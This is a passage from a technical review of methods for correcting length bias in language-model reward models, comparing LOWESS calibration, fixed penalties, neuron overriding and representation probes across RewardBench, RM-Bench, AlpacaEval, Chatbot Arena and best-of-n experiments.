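Suppose a correction only shifts the reward model's preference towards shorter answers, so that accuracy falls by 4 points on pairs where the longer answer is better and rises by 4 points on pairs where the shorter one is. On a set with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, overall accuracy stays the same. On RewardBench, where the shorter answer is better in 60% of pairs, it rises by 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 points, and on Chat Hard it rises by 3.2 points. Chat Hard also counts for a quarter of the result, so a gain of 11.7 points there would produce the whole 2.93-point average gain even if nothing changed elsewhere.

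Varying the calibration strength γ gives some idea of how much the lean matters:

| γ | Average gain | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 6.57 | −0.85 |
| 0.8 | 2.67 | 7.81 | −0.89 |
| 1.0 | 2.93 | 9.01 | −1.03 |
| 1.2 | 3.03 | 9.58 | −2.19 |
| 1.4 | 3.14 | 10.26 | −3.08 |
| 1.5 | 3.09 | 10.17 | −3.47 |

The average gain rises until the correction strength reaches 1.4, where the scores already favour short answers. That strength is right, according to the formula, for a set of pairs on which quality falls by 0.29 points for every point that the bias adds. But the average improves by only 0.2 points between 1.0 and 1.4, while the worst loss triples, so a developer with a single reward model would risk a much larger loss for a small expected gain.

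Huang and colleagues also tested a variant of the fixed penalty. They first standardized each reward model's scores, so that a given penalty meant the same for all of them, and then tried ten penalty sizes. The best gained 2.75 points on average, or 94% of what LOWESS gained. They used the same slope for all 33 models, whether or not the models preferred long answers, and did not fit it to any model's trend. They did choose the penalty's size on the test pairs, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. Even so, any moderate penalty on length seems to achieve much of the improvement on RewardBench, and estimating each model's trend adds little.

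### Results by which answer is longer

Measuring accuracy separately on pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter can show whether a correction improved the scores or merely shifted them in a direction that suits the benchmark, which an average over all pairs can't show. Zhao and colleagues point out that a length-biased reward model does well on pairs where the better answer is longer simply by favoring longer answers, so high accuracy on those pairs alone means little.

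In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues published such a comparison for two reward models from 2024, FsfairX and GRM-gemma2-2B (GRM below). They scored the same RewardBench pairs without correction, with the fixed penalty, with LOWESS at Huang and colleagues' settings, and with their own method, which overrides some of the reward model's neurons. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Scores | FsfairX: better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Overall | GRM: better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Overall |
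|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 95.14 | 77.93 | 86.68 | 89.94 | 89.34 | 88.96 |
| Fixed penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 89.67 | 88.14 | 90.99 | 89.13 |
| LOWESS | 93.45 | 85.95 | 90.08 | 90.62 | 88.35 | 88.71 |
| Neuron method | 95.25 | 78.02 | 86.80 | 90.17 | 89.42 | 89.13 |

(The overall figures are not simple averages of the two sides, since GRM's is lower than both. They may give each part of the benchmark equal weight.)

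For FsfairX, LOWESS lost 1.7 points on one side and gained 8.0 on the other, which is still a gain of 3.2 points when both sides have equal weight. The lean towards short answers therefore can't explain this improvement, which is the best evidence from RewardBench that the correction works as intended.

GRM was already balanced, and LOWESS made it slightly worse. Accuracy rose where the longer answer was better and fell where the shorter one was, so the correction must have raised the scores of long answers relative to short ones. GRM's scores must therefore fall with length on these pairs, at least over much of the range. Part of that fall is probably justified, given how often the shorter answer is correct in this set, and removing it made the results worse.

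### RM-Bench

RM-Bench is designed to separate content from style. It covers chat, maths, code and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, each written in several styles, from concise to long with markdown formatting. On the Easy split the right answer has the more elaborate style, on Normal both have the same style, and on Hard the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The overall score is the average of the three. A rule that always picked the plainer answer would fail on Easy and succeed on Hard, so a preference for short answers alone does not raise the overall score.

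Shinoda and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Scores | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| FsfairX, LOWESS | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| FsfairX, neuron method | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 71.24 |
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
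| GRM, LOWESS | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 68.89 |
| GRM, neuron method | 86.18 | 71.87 | 47.59 | 68.55 |

A score that ignored style would be about equally accurate on Easy and Hard. Uncorrected, FsfairX does 39 points better on Easy. After LOWESS it does 20 points better on Hard, so the correction replaced a strong preference for elaborate answers with a fairly strong preference for plain ones. The 29 points lost on Easy and the 30 gained on Hard roughly cancel, so neither change shows in the overall score. If the gap changes linearly with γ, it would close at about γ = 0.65. For GRM, full subtraction reduced the gap from 41 points to 2.6.

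Even a perfect correction could not have raised the overall score much. Suppose that FsfairX's score margins are normally distributed, and that style shifts them up on Easy and down on Hard by the same amount. Accuracies of 88.4% on Easy and 49.8% on Hard then imply average margins of 1.20 and 0.00 standard deviations, respectively. Without the shift, both averages would be 0.60 standard deviations, which corresponds to an accuracy of 72.4%. Using this accuracy for both Easy and Hard and leaving Normal unchanged gives an overall score of 73.5, only 2.2 points above the uncorrected score. The overall score on balanced pairs is therefore a weak test of bias, because even a large bias can lower it only slightly.

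The fixed penalty had the best overall score for both reward models, though for GRM it led LOWESS by only 0.05 points. It was a conservative correction, leaving gaps of 23 points for FsfairX and 33 for GRM. The constant of 0.001 suits these two models partly by luck, as the case of Eurus-RM-7b shows.

It is unclear why LOWESS overshot on FsfairX. The independence assumption is unlikely to be the main problem, because right and wrong answers come in the same styles and length is a weak predictor of which is right. A more likely cause is the pooled fit, which can turn score differences between prompts into a penalty on the longer answer within each pair. RM-Bench's four subjects would easily produce such differences, since a typical answer about code and a typical answer to a harmful request differ in both length and score. Another possible cause is that the score also depends on formatting,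 and the length curve picks up some of that effect.

GRM's results also show that a length trend depends on the set of answers as well as the reward model. On RewardBench, LOWESS raised GRM's scores for long answers relative to short ones, and on RM-Bench it lowered them. A developer who fitted the curve on RewardBench and applied it to RM-Bench would probably have pushed the scores in the wrong direction. Lamparth and colleagues state more generally that the estimated reliance on a feature depends jointly on the reward model, the chosen features and the data, and that fitting on different answers gives a different value.

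*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a similar reversal after reweighting training pairs. Its method, patterning, changes the weight of each pair to steer what a reward model learns, then retrains the model. As a comparison, the paper set the weights by length alone, giving less weight to pairs whose preferred answer was longer. Accuracy fell by 41 points on Easy, to 46.3%, and rose by 30 points on Hard, to 72.0%. The paper describes this as a probe, with its strength copied from the main method and not tuned to work well. Still, the result suggests that correcting for length alone generally risks overshooting, whether during training or afterwards.

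### Overriding neurons

Shinoda and colleagues propose a method that finds the neurons in the reward model whose activations vary with length or other surface features, and holds those activations at fixed values while the model scores an answer. A neuron is one unit of the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input.

1. **Measure the features.** For each answer in 500 RewardBench pairs, compute five quantities: its length in characters, its number of paragraph breaks, its number of exclamation marks, its number of bold markers, and the share of its tokens that also occur in the prompt.
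2. **Rank the neurons.** Record every neuron's activation after the last token, and compute its rank correlation with each feature. For each feature, select the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest.
3. **Fix their activations.** When scoring a new answer, replace the activation of each selected neuron with its median over the 500 pairs.

With $m^*$ for these medians, the margin between two answers becomes

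$$r(q,y_1; m^*) - r(q,y_2; m^*).$$

In causal terms, this is meant to measure the direct effect of the answer on the score, with the path through the selected neurons blocked. Unlike LOWESS, the method can remove a length signal without assuming that length adds the same bonus to every answer. However, it requires labels and access to the model's internals. Shinoda and colleagues chose $k$ for each feature from seven values, which allows 16,807 combinations, and ran 100 trials of an automatic search on the 500 labelled pairs. They left those pairs out of the RewardBench test.

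The search selected 21,500 neurons in GRM, or 1.7% of the total, and 1,900 in FsfairX, or under 0.1%. Most strongly correlated neurons are in the early layers. Those correlated with length are mainly in the part of the attention mechanism that forms queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids the trade-off between the two sides, while both LOWESS and the penalty usually gain on one by losing on the other. The tables support this, but mostly because the method changes so little. None of its reported RewardBench figures differs from the uncorrected one by more than 0.23 points, which is only a handful of the roughly 2,500 test pairs. FsfairX still scores 17 points higher when the better answer is longer, and its gap between Easy and Hard on RM-Bench grew slightly, from 38.6 to 39.9 points. The method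 fixed over ten times as many neurons in GRM, where the gap narrowed from 41.0 to 38.6. On pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell by about a point for GRM and 0.7 for FsfairX, even though paragraph breaks are one of the five features.

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the small number of neurons chosen for FsfairX may explain its weak results, and that better tuning might help. The tuning data could also be part of the problem. If the search selects settings for accuracy on RewardBench pairs, it does not specifically favor those that balance Easy and Hard on another benchmark.

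### Newer reward models and RewardBench 2

All of these results concern reward models of 2024 or earlier. Fein and colleagues tested a different length correction on the five reward models from the first section's table, four of them recent. They look for a direction in the model's last internal representation that separates long answers from short ones. With $\bar h_{\text{long}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{short}}$ for the average representations of verbose and concise correct answers to the same maths questions, the direction and the correction are

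$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}} \rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

The reward model then computes its score from $h_{\text{new}}$, which has no component along $p$. On the maths pairs, removing that component reduced the difference in accuracy between concise and verbose correct answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. It lowered the scores of long answers in the DeBERTa model and raised them in models that penalized verbosity.

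On RewardBench 2, the average accuracy of the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the correction. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction doesn't significantly reduce accuracy, based on a statistical test that rules out a loss of 5 points or more. They chose that margin because it matches the spread among the top models on the leaderboard. The margin is wide, exceeding the average gain from LOWESS on the original RewardBench.

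The correlation with length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues regard this rise as the intended result, since the model had ranked wordy correct answers too low. LOWESS would have lowered that correlation towards zero.

In *Patterning in Practice*, length-only retraining lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 9.4 points, while patterning lowered it by 1.5. The drop in accuracy on RM-Bench was therefore not just due to that benchmark's artificial styles.

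### What accuracy on pairs leaves open

Accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, so it doesn't measure changes in the difference between the two scores, and those changes matter in reinforcement learning. A correction can also leave accuracy unchanged by reversing as many correct rankings as incorrect ones, so Huang and colleagues counted reversals separately.

The labels also limit what these tests can show. If annotators themselves favour long answers, as the lawyers in JudgmentBench may have done, a correction that removes a real bias will lower measured accuracy. Benchmarks such as RM-Bench, which determine correctness independently of style, avoid this problem, but their pairs are less natural. Their results are most informative when the splits are compared, because it is hard to get similar accuracy on Easy and Hard, with no loss on Normal, by simply shifting scores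 towards short or long answers.

Success on fixed pairs is also weak evidence about the answers that a language model writes after tuning on the corrected scores. The proof by Lamparth and colleagues applies to ranking accuracy and win rates too, so neither metric can distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved to another feature. The relation between length and score may change in the new answers, as it did for GRM between the two benchmarks.

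Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 methods for reducing biases in preference learning and found that none was published with the evidence needed to rule out these failures. They recommend applying the corrected score to at least two language models, through best-of-n selection or tuning, and measuring changes in the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model had the highest overall accuracy on both benchmarks, but language models tuned on its choices often did worse than those tuned on the choices of much smaller, corrected reward models.

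## Agreement with human and GPT-4 rankings of models

A reward model can also rank language models, but if it has a length bias, it will rank wordy language models too high. Huang and colleagues tested whether calibration corrects this. They used eight reward models from 2024 to score 184 language models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, then ranked the language models by their average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

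These eight reward models needed correction more than most. Huang and colleagues chose them from the ten best conventional reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard by excluding two that showed little length bias, so the results may not apply to models like those two. One of the eight got none of 17 test pairs right in a small benchmark designed to expose a preference for length.

The rankings were compared with two leaderboards. AlpacaEval 2 ranks the 184 models by length-controlled win rates, based on GPT-4's judgments. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The comparison used three Arena rankings: one from February 2024, one from August 2024 that covers more models, and the August ranking adjusted for length.

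### Rank correlations

The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over the eight reward models, with the range for LOWESS in the last column.

| Leaderboard | Uncorrected | Fixed penalty | Length-controlled regression | Local average | LOWESS | LOWESS, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.903–0.969 |
| Arena, February | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.914–0.971 |
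| Arena, August | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.895 | 0.822–0.951 |
| Arena, August, length-adjusted | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.919 | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.868–0.961 |

LOWESS raised the average correlation with AlpacaEval 2 from 0.896 to 0.940. If the scores behind the rankings are roughly normally distributed, the share of model pairs ranked in the opposite order fell from about 14% to about 11%.

The paper's text highlights the best cases. GRM-llama3-8B-distill's ranking has a correlation of 0.975 with the February Arena using the local average, compared with 0.971 using LOWESS and 0.972 using even the fixed penalty. FsfairX's ranking has a correlation of 0.951 with the August Arena using LOWESS. The text also reports 0.975 for the calibrated FsfairX on AlpacaEval 2, but the paper's chart shows that value for the length-controlled regression and 0.969 for LOWESS.

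The fixed penalty's low averages are partly due to one reward model, internlm2-7b-reward, whose correlation with the August Arena fell from 0.905 to 0.641. As on RewardBench, the penalty hardly affected Eurus-RM-7b.

Applying the penalty before LOWESS also did worse than LOWESS alone, with an average of 0.894 on the February Arena. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the larger length differences on AlpacaEval. But the two procedures should be equivalent, so the cause may be the same discrepancy as on RewardBench. If the code subtracts a curve fitted to the unpenalized scores, it corrects for length twice.

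Small differences in correlation are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The Arena correlations cover only models that appear on both leaderboards. Dubois and colleagues, whose February ranking the comparison reuses, had 38 such models. With 38 models, a correlation of 0.97 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.93 to 0.99. The difference between two methods on the same models can be estimated more precisely, but even the well-known rise from 0.94 to 0.98 when Dubois and colleagues added length control to AlpacaEval had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07.

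Agreement with AlpacaEval 2 is also a weaker test than agreement with people. AlpacaEval 2 already removes an estimated effect of length, so removing length from another ranking will tend to bring the two closer, whether or not either measures quality better. And GPT-4's judgments are only a proxy. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of language model judges with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

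Applying LOWESS to GPT-4's raw pairwise judgments also raised their correlation with the February Arena, from 0.927 to 0.974, almost the same as AlpacaEval 2's 0.975. The correlation with the August Arena hardly changed, going from 0.944 to 0.947.

### Gameability

Gameability measures how much a developer can raise a model's win rate by telling it to write more. Dubois and colleagues asked the same language model to answer normally, with as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information. They took the normalized standard deviation of the three win rates. Huang and colleagues used the same three prompts on five language models and averaged the results.

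GPT-4 Turbo had a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise, 50.0% normally and 64.3% when told to be detailed. The standard deviation of these three rates was 38% of their mean. The length-controlled win rates were 41.9%, 50.0% and 51.6%, with a standard deviation of 9% of the mean.

For the eight reward models, gameability was as follows:

| Correction | Lowest | Average | Highest |
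|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 30.2% | 37.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 12.1% | 21.0% | 37.8% |
| Length-controlled regression | 9.5% | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| Local average | 8.8% | 10.3% | 12.2% |
| LOWESS | 9.0% | 10.1% | 11.8% |

LOWESS made all eight reward models about as hard to game as AlpacaEval 2, which had a gameability of 11%. The fixed penalty again failed on Eurus-RM-7b, where gameability stayed at 37.8%.

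Huang and colleagues swap two figures in their text, giving 11.05% for AlpacaEval 1 and 27.9% for AlpacaEval 2. Their chart labels them the other way round, which matches the raw win rate of 25 to 26% and the length-controlled win rate of 10% that Dubois and colleagues report. Huang and colleagues use "AlpacaEval 1" for the raw win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, but Dubois and colleagues call this AlpacaEval 2.0 in one passage.

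The drop in gameability somewhat overstates the improvement, because gameability is measured relative to the average win rate. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, length control reduced the gap between the detailed and concise prompts only from 13.8 to 12.2 points. But the average of the three win rates rose from 16% to 29%, so gameability fell by about half. On the log-odds scale, which accounts for the different starting points, the gap shrank from 1.07 to 0.62. This is still a real improvement, though smaller than the one for GPT-4 Turbo.

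Zero gameability isn't necessarily the right target either. A request for detail can produce a more useful answer, which may deserve a higher score, and an evaluator that ignored the answers would have zero gameability.

### Voters who prefer long answers

The Arena is a sensible standard only if its voters can judge quality. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and warn that internet users may notice surface features more than factual errors.

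In August 2024, the Arena's organisers estimated how much such features affect votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a logistic regression that predicts each vote from the two models' strengths and from differences in style. The difference in length enters as a share of the combined length,

$$\frac{|y_A| - |y_B|}{|y_A| + |y_B|},$$

so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. After normalizing the features, LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. With length as the only style feature, its coefficient was 0.267. If normalizing means scaling to a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 57% of the votes between equally strong models.

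Leaving length out of the regression raised the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for longer responses. Adjusting for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 8th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th.

The reward models' rankings reflect this preference among voters. All eight agreed better with the raw August Arena than with the length-adjusted one before correction, and the reverse was true after LOWESS. The average correlation rose by 0.068 with the adjusted Arena but by only 0.010 with the raw one. For two reward models, the correlation with the raw Arena fell, from 0.905 to 0.882 for internlm2-7b-reward and from 0.868 to 0.822 for BTRM-Qwen2-7b.

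The correction substantially improves agreement with the length-adjusted Arena ranking but barely improves agreement with the raw one. The adjusted ranking is the better standard if voters' preference for long answers is pure bias, but not if those answers deserve the votes. LMSYS's analysis can't show which is true because it is observational. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate, so the adjustment may remove deserved credit along with bias.

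The February Arena's votes are also unadjusted, yet LOWESS raised the average correlation with its ranking by 0.10. GPT-4's judgments show the same contrast between February and August, so the cause is probably the Arena data and not the reward models. The August ranking includes more models, and perhaps length and quality are more strongly correlated among the added ones, but Huang and colleagues don't examine this.

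More recent votes show an even clearer association with length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from ordinary conversations, in which users occasionally compare an answer from their current model with one from another model. The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1. When two answers differed by 2,000 tokens, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%, and the rest were ties. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st place to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th, while Claude Opus 4 rose from 6th to 3rd.

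If the models that write more are also better, these win rates include that advantage, and 2,000 tokens is a very large difference. Most of the prompts are also conversational, with coding making up 12.4% and reasoning 4.0%, so the votes are weaker evidence about technical work. Such data can also easily mislead. For example, users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate waiting with careful thought, but says the regression may be missing some other cause.

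The JudgmentBench experiment with lawyers is stronger evidence that length itself affects people's choices, because it reversed which answer was longer. But it doesn't fully separate length from quality either.

Length is only one of the surface features that might sway votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and emotional tone to the regression. A reward model calibrated only for length could still favour models that write in a cheerful tone.

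### From rankings to single answers

A reward model can rank language models well even if it often picks the wrong answer in a single comparison, because random errors average out over 805 instructions. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 70% of instructions, and a reward model agrees with them on only 60% of individual comparisons, with errors that are independent and equally likely either way. It then prefers A's answer with probability

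$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54.$$

The standard error of this share over 805 instructions is about 0.018, so the reward model ranks A above B about 99% of the time. Someone using it to choose between two answers would still pick the worse answer on 40% of prompts.

The models on the leaderboard vary widely in quality, which also makes high correlations easier to get. Even a crude judge can tell a weak model like Falcon-7B-Instruct from Claude 3 Opus, which wins 29% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. This helps explain why the uncorrected reward models already had an average correlation of 0.896 with AlpacaEval 2.

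Some models write longer answers on nearly every instruction, so length bias doesn't average out across instructions. Removing it can therefore improve a ranking of models a lot without making the reward model better at choosing among several answers from one model. The length-controlled regression, for example, can't choose among one model's answers at all, yet its rankings agree with the leaderboards about as well as those of LOWESS.

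LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* tested which measures of a reward model predict how useful it is for training. The researchers used DPO to tune language models with different reward models, then collected Arena votes on the tuned models. Accuracy on individual pairs best predicted the tuned models' Arena scores. Spearman and Kendall rank correlations, the kind of measure used in the AlpacaEval experiment, were almost unrelated to those scores.

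## Best-of-n selection with calibrated scores

A reward model's random errors average out when it ranks language models, but not when it picks a single answer in best-of-n selection. The candidates usually come from one language model, so they tend to differ less in quality than the right and wrong answers in a benchmark pair, and a modest bonus for length can therefore decide more of the choices. Because selection compares only answers to the same prompt, only the trend between length and score among those answers matters.

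Taking the highest of many scores also magnifies a bias. Suppose the scores and lengths of the answers to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. On average, the selected answer is then longer than the typical answer to that prompt by

$$\rho\, e_n \text{ standard deviations of length},$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal values. It is 0.56 for two answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. With a correlation of 0.2, the higher-scoring answer in a pair is 0.11 standard deviations longer than average, and the best of 64 is 0.47 longer.

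LOWESS and the other estimators correct the average score at each length, but selection depends on the highest scores. Suppose a prompt has 32 short answers and 32 long ones, and both groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0. The standard deviation is 1 for the short answers and 1.5 for the long ones. There is no trend to subtract, but a long answer has the highest score about nine times in ten. A test on pairs would miss this preference because a random long answer beats a random short one half the time.

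### A test with 64 answers per prompt

Fein et al. and Lamparth et al. report the same best-of-64 experiment, in papers from March and May 2026. They used the five reward models in the first section's table, which are the 2023 DeBERTa model and four recent ones. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote 64 answers to each prompt. For AlpacaEval, the researchers fitted each correction on 293 prompts and tested it on 512 others. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, they fitted it on 512 prompts and tested it on 807 others.

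The experiment compares LOWESS with the length probe from Fein and colleagues' RewardBench 2 test. The probe removes a direction from the reward model's last internal representation. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built a new direction without quality labels, using the two longest and two shortest of the 64 answers to each of the 293 prompts.

Each prompt contributes two answers to each average that defines the direction, so anything shared by all of a prompt's answers cancels out. The probe therefore depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, while the LOWESS curve comes from answers pooled across prompts.

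The probe also subtracts something different from the score. If the score is a linear function $r = w^\top h + c$ of the representation $h$, removing the unit direction $p$ gives

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (w^\top p)(p^\top h).$$

LOWESS subtracts the same amount from any two answers of equal length, but the amount the probe subtracts can differ between them because it depends on $p^\top h$, the position of the answer's representation along the length direction. If thoroughness or formatting shifts the representation in the same direction, the probe also removes some of the credit for those qualities.

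Fein and colleagues tested how much information about length lies along a single direction. They trained a linear classifier to tell long answers from short ones, removed the direction it relied on, and trained a second classifier. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the chance of ranking a random long answer above a random short one fell from 99.6% to 50.9%, about the same as guessing. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 100% to 77%, so much of the information about length remained after one direction was removed.

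### Results on AlpacaEval

The win rates below compare answers chosen with the corrected score against answers chosen with the same reward model's uncorrected score. A rate of 50% means the correction made no difference. The correlations are between score and length among the 64 answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | With LOWESS | With probe | Length-controlled win rate, LOWESS | Length-controlled win rate, probe |
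|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.43% | 54.42% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.65% | 46.23% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.07% | 51.48% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.24% | 51.69% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.19% | 51.76% |

Across all answers to the test prompts, LOWESS cut the mean absolute correlation to 0.037, as intended. The curve was fitted on other prompts, unlike in Huang and colleagues' subset test, so a LOWESS fit can carry over to new prompts of the same kind, at least when the same language model writes the answers.

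LOWESS did badly within prompts, leaving all four recent reward models with a negative correlation between score and length. Three had started with a positive correlation, while AllenAI-Llama-8B's was already negative and moved further from zero. By the formula above, the answer that Skywork-Qwen-0.6B selects would go from about 0.2 standard deviations longer than average to about 0.5 shorter. The mean absolute correlation over the five models rose from 0.103 to 0.116 with LOWESS and fell to 0.035 with the probe.

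With LOWESS, the win rate was below 50% for two reward models, above it for two and about even for Skywork-Llama-8B, and no change exceeded 1.8 points. Lamparth and colleagues count the two losses as failures of the correction but can't tell what went wrong. The correction may have removed something useful, or the selected answers may have gained more of another feature that raises the reward model's score, such as confidence, which the experiment didn't measure.

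The papers mark every win rate as significantly different from 50% except the one for Skywork-Llama-8B with LOWESS, but they give no confidence intervals. DeBERTa's 50.43% is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which implies a standard error of about 0.2 points and a 95% interval of roughly 50.0% to 50.8%. A simple count of wins and losses over 512 prompts would have a standard error of 2.2 points. Graded preferences and prompts on which both scores select the same answer reduce the error, but a tenfold reduction seems too large. The significance tests may leave out the uncertainty in the length regression itself, in which case the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

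The length-controlled win rate is also an imperfect measure because it still varies with answer length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a model whose length-controlled rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length of its answers changed. A correction that selects shorter answers could therefore lower the win rate through their length alone.

A smaller correlation between score and length within prompts did not reliably go with better answers. After LOWESS calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest preference for short answers in the table, yet it also had the highest win rate of the models calibrated with LOWESS. The probe reduced the correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B almost to zero but produced the lowest win rate of all, 46.23%. That model's slight preference for short answers may have been justified, or the probe may have removed something useful along with it.

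### Results on grade-school maths

GSM8K questions have known answers, so accuracy on them doesn't depend on a judge that might itself favour some lengths.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | With LOWESS | With probe | Accuracy, uncorrected | With LOWESS | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
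| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Before correction, the four recent models had almost no preference for length among answers to the same question. LOWESS made each of them prefer longer answers. This implies that the fitted curve falls with length over much of the range, so subtracting it raises the scores of long answers. The curve probably falls because hard questions need longer solutions and a small language model answers them wrong more often, which gives long solutions lower scores across questions. LOWESS corrects for those lower scores even among answers to the same question, where the reward model had not penalized length.

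The loss of 3.6 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B is 29 of the 807 questions. It is significant at the 5% level if the correction changed the outcome, in either direction, on fewer than about 220 questions. The other changes with LOWESS are of five questions or fewer and may well be noise. Average accuracy over the five reward models fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

The probe raised the average to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The average for the four recent models stayed at 69.4%. DeBERTa's results also show that removing the correlation with length is not enough to improve accuracy. LOWESS and the probe both brought its correlation within 0.02 of zero, but accuracy fell by half a point with LOWESS and rose by 3.6 points with the probe. The probe may have removed other misleading features that correlate with length, or LOWESS may have left a length preference among the top-scoring answers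 that an average correlation doesn't measure.

This is a single experiment, run by the developers of one of the two methods, with only one small language model generating the answers. They also kept LOWESS at full strength for every reward model, as Huang and colleagues did in their main tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker correction would have avoided the losses.

### Reward models that score reasoning steps

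Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CoLD*, tested both of Huang and colleagues' estimators on a process reward model, which gives each step of a solution to a maths problem a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the solution is correct so far. They trained the model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 solution steps that people marked as right or wrong. They found that such models tend to score a step higher when repetition or rewording makes it longer without changing its meaning.

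Three language models generated solutions to problems from the MATH500 and GSM-Plus test sets, and the reward model chose the best of 16 for each problem. Eight of the 16 were original solutions, and the rest were longer copies made by repeating each step or by asking another language model, DeepSeek, to reword it more verbosely. In a manual check of 300 rewordings, 95.3% kept the original meaning.

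Both the local average and LOWESS selected fewer correct solutions than the uncorrected scores did, for all three language models and on both test sets. For solutions by Llama-3-70B, the average accuracy was 57.9% without correction and 54.3% with LOWESS. (The paper prints 47.2% for LOWESS, which doesn't match its own results on the two test sets.)

A lengthened copy of a solution is almost always correct exactly when the original is, so replacing one with the other hardly affects accuracy. The losses in accuracy must come from cases where the correction replaced a correct solution with a different one that was wrong, which means it did more than cancel the advantage of lengthened copies.

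Differences between problems may again explain part of the trend between length and score. Process reward models learn from steps labeled right or wrong, not from pairs of answers to one prompt, so their scores are meant to be comparable across problems. If steps in hard problems are longer and more often wrong, the trend pooled across problems partly reflects real differences in correctness.

The limited range of the scores could make this worse. Scores of 0.99 and 0.97 differ by only 0.02, so a small length correction can reverse their order, even though their log-odds differ by 1.1. Fitting the trend to log-odds would avoid this. Zheng and colleagues give no details of how they fitted the two baselines, so it isn't clear which explanation applies.

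On the Llama-3-70B solutions, a fixed penalty lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 43.2% on MATH500 and raised it from 71.0% to 71.5% on GSM-Plus.

The method that Zheng and colleagues propose trains a second, smaller network to estimate the length bias. In the version that leaves the reward model unchanged, training minimizes

$$\rho_{\text{wrong}}^2 + \rho_{\text{right}}^2,$$

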